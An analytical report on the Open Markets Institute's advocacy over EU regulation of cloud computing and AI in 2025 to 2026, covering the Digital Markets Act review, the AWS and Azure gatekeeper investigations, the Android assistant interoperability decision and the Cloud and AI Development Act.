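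OMI's concerns about dependence have held up better. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's computing contracts, but it kept a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, which agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. A month later, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which committed to spending $30 billion on Azure. These deals gave the developers a wider choice of suppliers, but much of their spending still went to the same few cloud companies.

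Von Thun and Hanley raised the possibility in 2024 that the developers could also become gatekeepers. OpenAI had just opened a store for customised versions of ChatGPT. They thought the store might bring some needed competition to Apple's and Google's app stores, but that OpenAI could later charge app developers excessive fees if most AI apps came to depend on its technology.

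## 2025 to 2026: the Digital Markets Act, cloud computing and AI models

In 2025 the Commission asked for views on how well the DMA was working. OMI Europe replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had become so powerful that their models were almost infrastructure for other businesses. It wanted the Commission to designate the companies behind leading chatbots as gatekeepers, along with all three "hyperscalers", the largest cloud providers.

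### The submission to the DMA review

The Open Markets Institute complained that the Commission had so far done nothing under the DMA about cloud computing or AI. It asked the Commission to designate Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as soon as possible. It thought some duties could apply to them at once, such as letting customers take their data elsewhere, but that others would need rewriting first, including those on interoperability, fair terms, tying products together and favouring one's own services.

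On AI, the group asked the Commission to designate Apple, Amazon and OpenAI as gatekeepers for their assistants and chatbots, and to investigate adding foundation models to the list of core platform services. In the meantime, it wanted the Commission to stop existing gatekeepers from combining data across services to train models, and from making people sign up for an AI service to use another service.

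The two AI requests would help businesses in different ways. Suppose a travel company builds a booking tool on OpenAI's model and also wants ChatGPT users to find it when they ask for a hotel. Designating ChatGPT as a virtual assistant could help the company reach those users. But it would do little to limit the price OpenAI charges for the model or stop OpenAI from withdrawing access, so OMI also wanted a category for models.

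A common objection is that AI agents don't fit the DMA's categories. The law defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices. An agent that orders a taxi fits this definition well, while a chatbot that only answers questions fits it less well. An agent that searches the web, compares products and buys one could also be classed as a search engine or a marketplace, each with different duties. OMI conceded that parts of the DMA "fit uneasily" with cloud and AI services, and said these services would probably also need sector-specific rules and competition cases. But its proposal to use the assistant category now would still leave the Commission arguing with companies over definitions.

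Others object that AI changes too fast for early rules, and the competition between model developers since 2024 lends that objection some support. OMI argues that this speed is a reason for the Commission to act before monopolies form, because they are extremely hard to break afterwards. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels economic think tank, makes a narrower case for early rules. It argues that most people carry only one phone, so an AI service that cannot work properly on it cannot reach them, and that competition cases can take a decade to produce a remedy. This argument is more convincing for phones than for models, since a business can usually change its model more easily than its customers can change their phones.

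### Why a rule for online shops fits cloud computing badly

*Taming the Hyperscalers*, OMI Europe's February 2026 report on cloud computing by von Thun and Colville, called for designation under the DMA and amendments to the law's duties. It asked for an explicit duty to give customers access on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. OMI Europe published a policy brief on the subject that September.

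The ban on ranking one's own products above rivals' is hard to apply to cloud computing. In Amazon's shop, a regulator can check compliance by comparing the search results with the products on offer. But cloud customers seldom choose from a ranked list, and a provider can favour its own software through its pricing instead.

Suppose a hospital rents servers from a hyperscaler for €10,000 a month and needs a database. The hyperscaler's own database costs €1,000, and an independent one that runs on the same servers costs €900. The hyperscaler can favour its own database without ranking any products, by offering 5% off the server bill to any customer who takes it. That discount is worth €500, so the hyperscaler's database effectively costs €500, and the independent company would have to cut its price by almost half to match it.

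Two other duties would probably not cover this either. The DMA forbids a gatekeeper from making people subscribe to one core platform service as a condition of using another, but offering a discount does not impose such a condition, and a database may not count as a core platform service. The existing duty to offer business users fair terms applies to app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to cloud computing.

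The hospital, however, pays less under this offer, and a ban on such discounts would raise its bill at first. OMI's case therefore depends on customers later losing more than they save, once they cannot leave. OMI cites the dominant cloud providers' profit margins of 20% to 40%, drawing on a study by the British regulator Ofcom, as evidence that customers already pay too much.

Opponents of regulation also point to the mismatch. *Is the DMA the Right Tool to Promote Competition in Cloud Computing?* (2026), from the technology trade body CCIA, described a conference debate on whether cloud computing, which mainly serves businesses, needs a more tailored approach than consumer platforms do. OMI also wants tailored rules, but wants designation to go ahead while the Commission writes them.

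Von Thun and Colville also renewed OMI's call to separate the cloud businesses from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, either by transferring them to new owners or by making them operate independently. A cloud company with no other products to promote would have little reason to offer the hospital that discount.

### The Commission's cloud investigations

On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened three investigations into cloud computing. Two examined whether AWS and Azure should be designated as gatekeepers, and the third examined whether the DMA's duties work for cloud services. The third was due to take about 18 months and could lead to updated duties, according to IBTimes UK's *EU Launches DMA Investigation into US Hyperscalers over Market Power*. Von Thun called the possible designations "an important first step" in the Open Markets Institute's *European Commission to Investigate Cloud Computing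 Services*. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology companies, also wanted the DMA to cover dominant cloud providers, and urged lawmakers in *The digital chessboard* to change the designation rules so that it would.

The Commission published its wider review of the DMA on 28 April 2026, concluding that the law "remains fit for purpose and does not need to be revised". The Open Markets Institute praised the enforcement so far but called the review a missed opportunity on cloud computing, AI and social media. It objected that the Commission had described AI as an area needing particular focus without committing to any concrete measure. *Cloud and AI in focus for DMA*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, noted that the Commission might still designate AI services as virtual assistants or create a new category for them.

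OMI got better news on 25 June, when the Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that, in its preliminary view, AWS and Azure should be gatekeepers even though they miss the numerical thresholds. It reasoned that both have large, long-standing customer bases, that switching away from them is expensive, and that their investments have far outpaced those of competitors, according to the European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). It also found that AI tools and partnerships had become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that AWS and Azure seemed to keep much of the new demand for AI within their own ecosystems. OMI had made a similar argument about the AI stack since 2023.

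The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, thinks the Commission has confused gatekeeping with size. ICLE's *Clouded Judgment* argues that the Commission has to prove each part of the legal test separately, including that the service is an important gateway between businesses and their customers. The objection is serious because an app developer that Apple shuts out of its store loses a main route to iPhone users, whereas a bank that leaves AWS can still reach its customers from another cloud. The Commission's answer depends on how difficult or expensive it is to switch clouds, so the final decisions will need good evidence of that.

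Amazon argued that the EU already regulates cloud computing through the Data Act, a 2023 law that makes it easier to change providers, and that more rules could discourage investment. *Brussels vs. Brussels*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that contradictory duties under the Data Act and the Digital Markets Act would slow the building of data centres in Europe. OMI says the laws should work "in tandem", which is a reasonable aim but does not settle what a company should do if they conflict.

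The Commission did not investigate Google Cloud. In the Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, von Thun warned in June that covering only Amazon and Microsoft risks giving Google "an unfair advantage". The group acknowledged that Google has a smaller share of the cloud market, but argued that its cloud business strengthens its position in search, advertising, video and AI. This argument has some legal basis, because the Commission considers how a company's businesses fit together when it assesses a gatekeeper. But Google Cloud itself would still have to be shown to be an important gateway, which is harder for the smallest of the three.

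The Commission planned to make its final decisions on AWS and Azure in November, but the date could slip, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). The date did slip, and as of 6 December 2026 the Commission had announced no final decision. *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) cites only two unnamed Reuters sources who expected the designations. The News International's headline that the EU "names" the two companies gatekeepers was therefore premature.

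| OMI Europe's request | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Designate AWS and Azure | Preliminary finding in favour; no final decision announced |
| Designate Google Cloud | Not part of the 2025 investigations; OMI repeated the request in June 2026 |
| Rewrite DMA duties for cloud computing | Investigation due to finish around May 2027 |
| Designate assistants and chatbots | No commitment in the April 2026 review, but still possible |
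| Add foundation models as a core platform service | No commitment in the review; the Commission may still consider a new category |

Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to comply after a final decision. If the Commission designated them in December, the deadline would fall in June 2027, weeks after the third investigation is due to end. The companies might therefore spend months adapting to duties the Commission is about to change.

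### Rival AI assistants on Android

The Commission has moved faster where it could apply an existing duty. The DMA requires Google to give other companies' services the same access to its Android operating system as its own. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI assistants, and on 16 July it issued a binding decision.

About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. Google's Gemini assistant can wake to a spoken phrase, read what is on the screen and carry out tasks in other apps, while rival assistants have had only restricted access to such functions. The decision requires Google to open 11 features free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers. With the user's consent, a rival assistant will be able to open a food delivery app in the background, choose a meal and fill in the address. Google has until 1 August 2027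 to make most of these changes, and until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

A second decision on the same day requires Google to share search data with competing search engines from January 2027. Chatbots that offer search can also receive the data (European Commission, *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android*, 2026).

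Critics of forced interoperability say it weakens security. The risk is real here, because an assistant that can read messages and operate other apps can do a lot of damage if it has a flaw or someone tricks it with hidden instructions. The Commission responded by letting Google restrict five of the features, including screen automation and access to data stored by apps, to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. Google must start accepting applications for certification by 1 May 2027, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks.

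This safeguard could give Google back some of the control the decision was meant to remove. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that the restricted features are among the most valuable to a competitor. Google would certify its own rivals, or set up the body that does, using vague criteria such as whether an assistant is "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". It could also suspend an assistant it believed was harming users. In an earlier case about Apple's devices, the Commission said that a gatekeeper must not have discretion over which companies benefit. Some screening still seems sensible for software with this much access, but an independent body could do it with less conflict of interest.

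In the summary of its DMA submission, OMI calls for interoperability between AI models without discussing the security risk. Its work on cloud computing offers a partial reply, which is that dependence on a few providers is itself dangerous because one failure can affect thousands of organisations. That is a good reason to have several suppliers, but it does not show that giving them access to a phone's most sensitive functions is safe.

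The Android decision also differs from what OMI had asked for. It places duties on Google as the owner of an operating system, and one of the main beneficiaries could be OpenAI, which OMI wants the Commission to regulate as a gatekeeper.

### The Cloud and AI Development Act

OMI also sought to influence the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the Commission was preparing and which was intended to expand Europe's computing capacity. In July 2025 OMI warned that the law would fail if it helped to build data centres without reducing the dominance of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. "Europe wouldn't outsource its power grid to three foreign corporations," von Thun said in OMI's *Open Markets Submits Recommendations on Cloud and AI Development Act*.

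The full response, the Open Markets Institute's *Cloud & AI Development Act*, proposed governing cloud computing as a public utility, with private owners but binding duties. Its main demands were:

- Ban unfair contracts, the bundling of cloud products, and fees for moving data out of a cloud.
- Require common data formats and make different providers' services work together.
- Make providers publish their prices, show that these are proportionate to costs, and offer them to every customer.
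- Create a public marketplace where customers can compare offers.
- Make providers report their computing capacity and emissions.
- Reserve a share of government contracts for smaller providers, particularly European ones, that use open standards.

It also repeated OMI's call to make the three companies sell most of their cloud operations.

From 12 January 2027, the Data Act bans data transfer fees for customers that move to another cloud provider. The Open Markets Institute objected that the ban covers only complete exits. A company that keeps its records with Amazon but regularly sends data to an AI developer on another cloud would still have to pay, although the Data Act limits the charge to the provider's own costs.

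The demand to report capacity is among the most persuasive. OMI attended a Commission workshop in June 2025 where it emerged that nobody knew how much computing capacity Europe had, and public spending on more is hard to justify without that figure. Publishing prices is riskier. It would help customers compare offers, but in a market with three large sellers it could also help the sellers match each other's prices. The response does not discuss this danger.

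OMI attributed Europe's lack of large cloud providers mainly to the exclusion of competitors, rather than to underinvestment or regulation. This is probably too simple, since OMI itself noted that European demand for cloud services had historically been low. The preface to a study by Manganelli, in *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, also lists fragmented markets, limited access to capital and unintended effects of EU rules as causes. OMI's doubts about generative AI also look weaker in hindsight. Its response warned of an "unreasonably hype-driven" investment bubble and said profitable uses remained elusive, but less than a year later the Commission found that AI was significantly increasing demand for cloud services.

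The Commission published its proposal in June 2026 as part of a Tech Sovereignty Package, together with an open-source strategy and a new law on chips. OMI Europe responded in September with *Exit Strategy*. Verdi and colleagues agreed with the Commission's diagnosis, noting that Europeans spend €264 billion a year on American cloud and software services. But they thought the measures had large loopholes. National governments would have wide discretion over the rules on cloud sovereignty, so a provider might face strict checks in one country and lenient ones in another. *Exit Strategy* called on the Commission to enforce these rules for major providers and to ban unsupported claims that a service is "sovereign".

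Verdi and colleagues also worried about who would own the new data centres. The Commission wants to triple Europe's capacity, partly through special zones that speed up construction. If American companies build most of it, Europe will have more computing power on its own soil but remain just as dependent on them. They therefore asked for conditions on projects in these zones, and for operators to pay for the grid upgrades they need. They also called for binding rules on buying open-source software and at least €20 billion for semiconductors in the EU's 2028 to 2034 budget, with priority for designing chips that run trained models.

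Such conditions would leave start-ups with less computing power to rent if they drove away the largest investors before European companies could replace them. OMI proposes combining the conditions with support for European alternatives, but those alternatives would take years to grow.

### Mergers, American pressure and the AI Act

The same wariness of scale explains OMI's criticism of the draft merger guidelines. A takeover that creates a bigger European cloud provider might reduce dependence on Amazon, but it would remove a competitor. OMI also wants the Commission to withstand pressure from Washington. OMI's response to the DMA review cited "credible reports" that the Commission was already delaying decisions for fear of retaliation from the Trump administration. The Commission has since ruled against Google on Android and search data, so any fear of retaliation has not stopped all enforcement.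 The delay to the cloud decisions fits OMI's concern, but the Commission may just have needed more time.

The AI Act plays little part in these campaigns. In its July 2025 response on cloud computing, OMI warned against relying on "voluntary self-regulation or non-binding codes of conduct". The warning concerned the market power of large technology companies, so it does not show OMI's position on the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models that the Commission published that month. OMI's demands on the DMA and the Tech Sovereignty Package also do not show its position on the 2025 to 2026 amendments to the AI Act.
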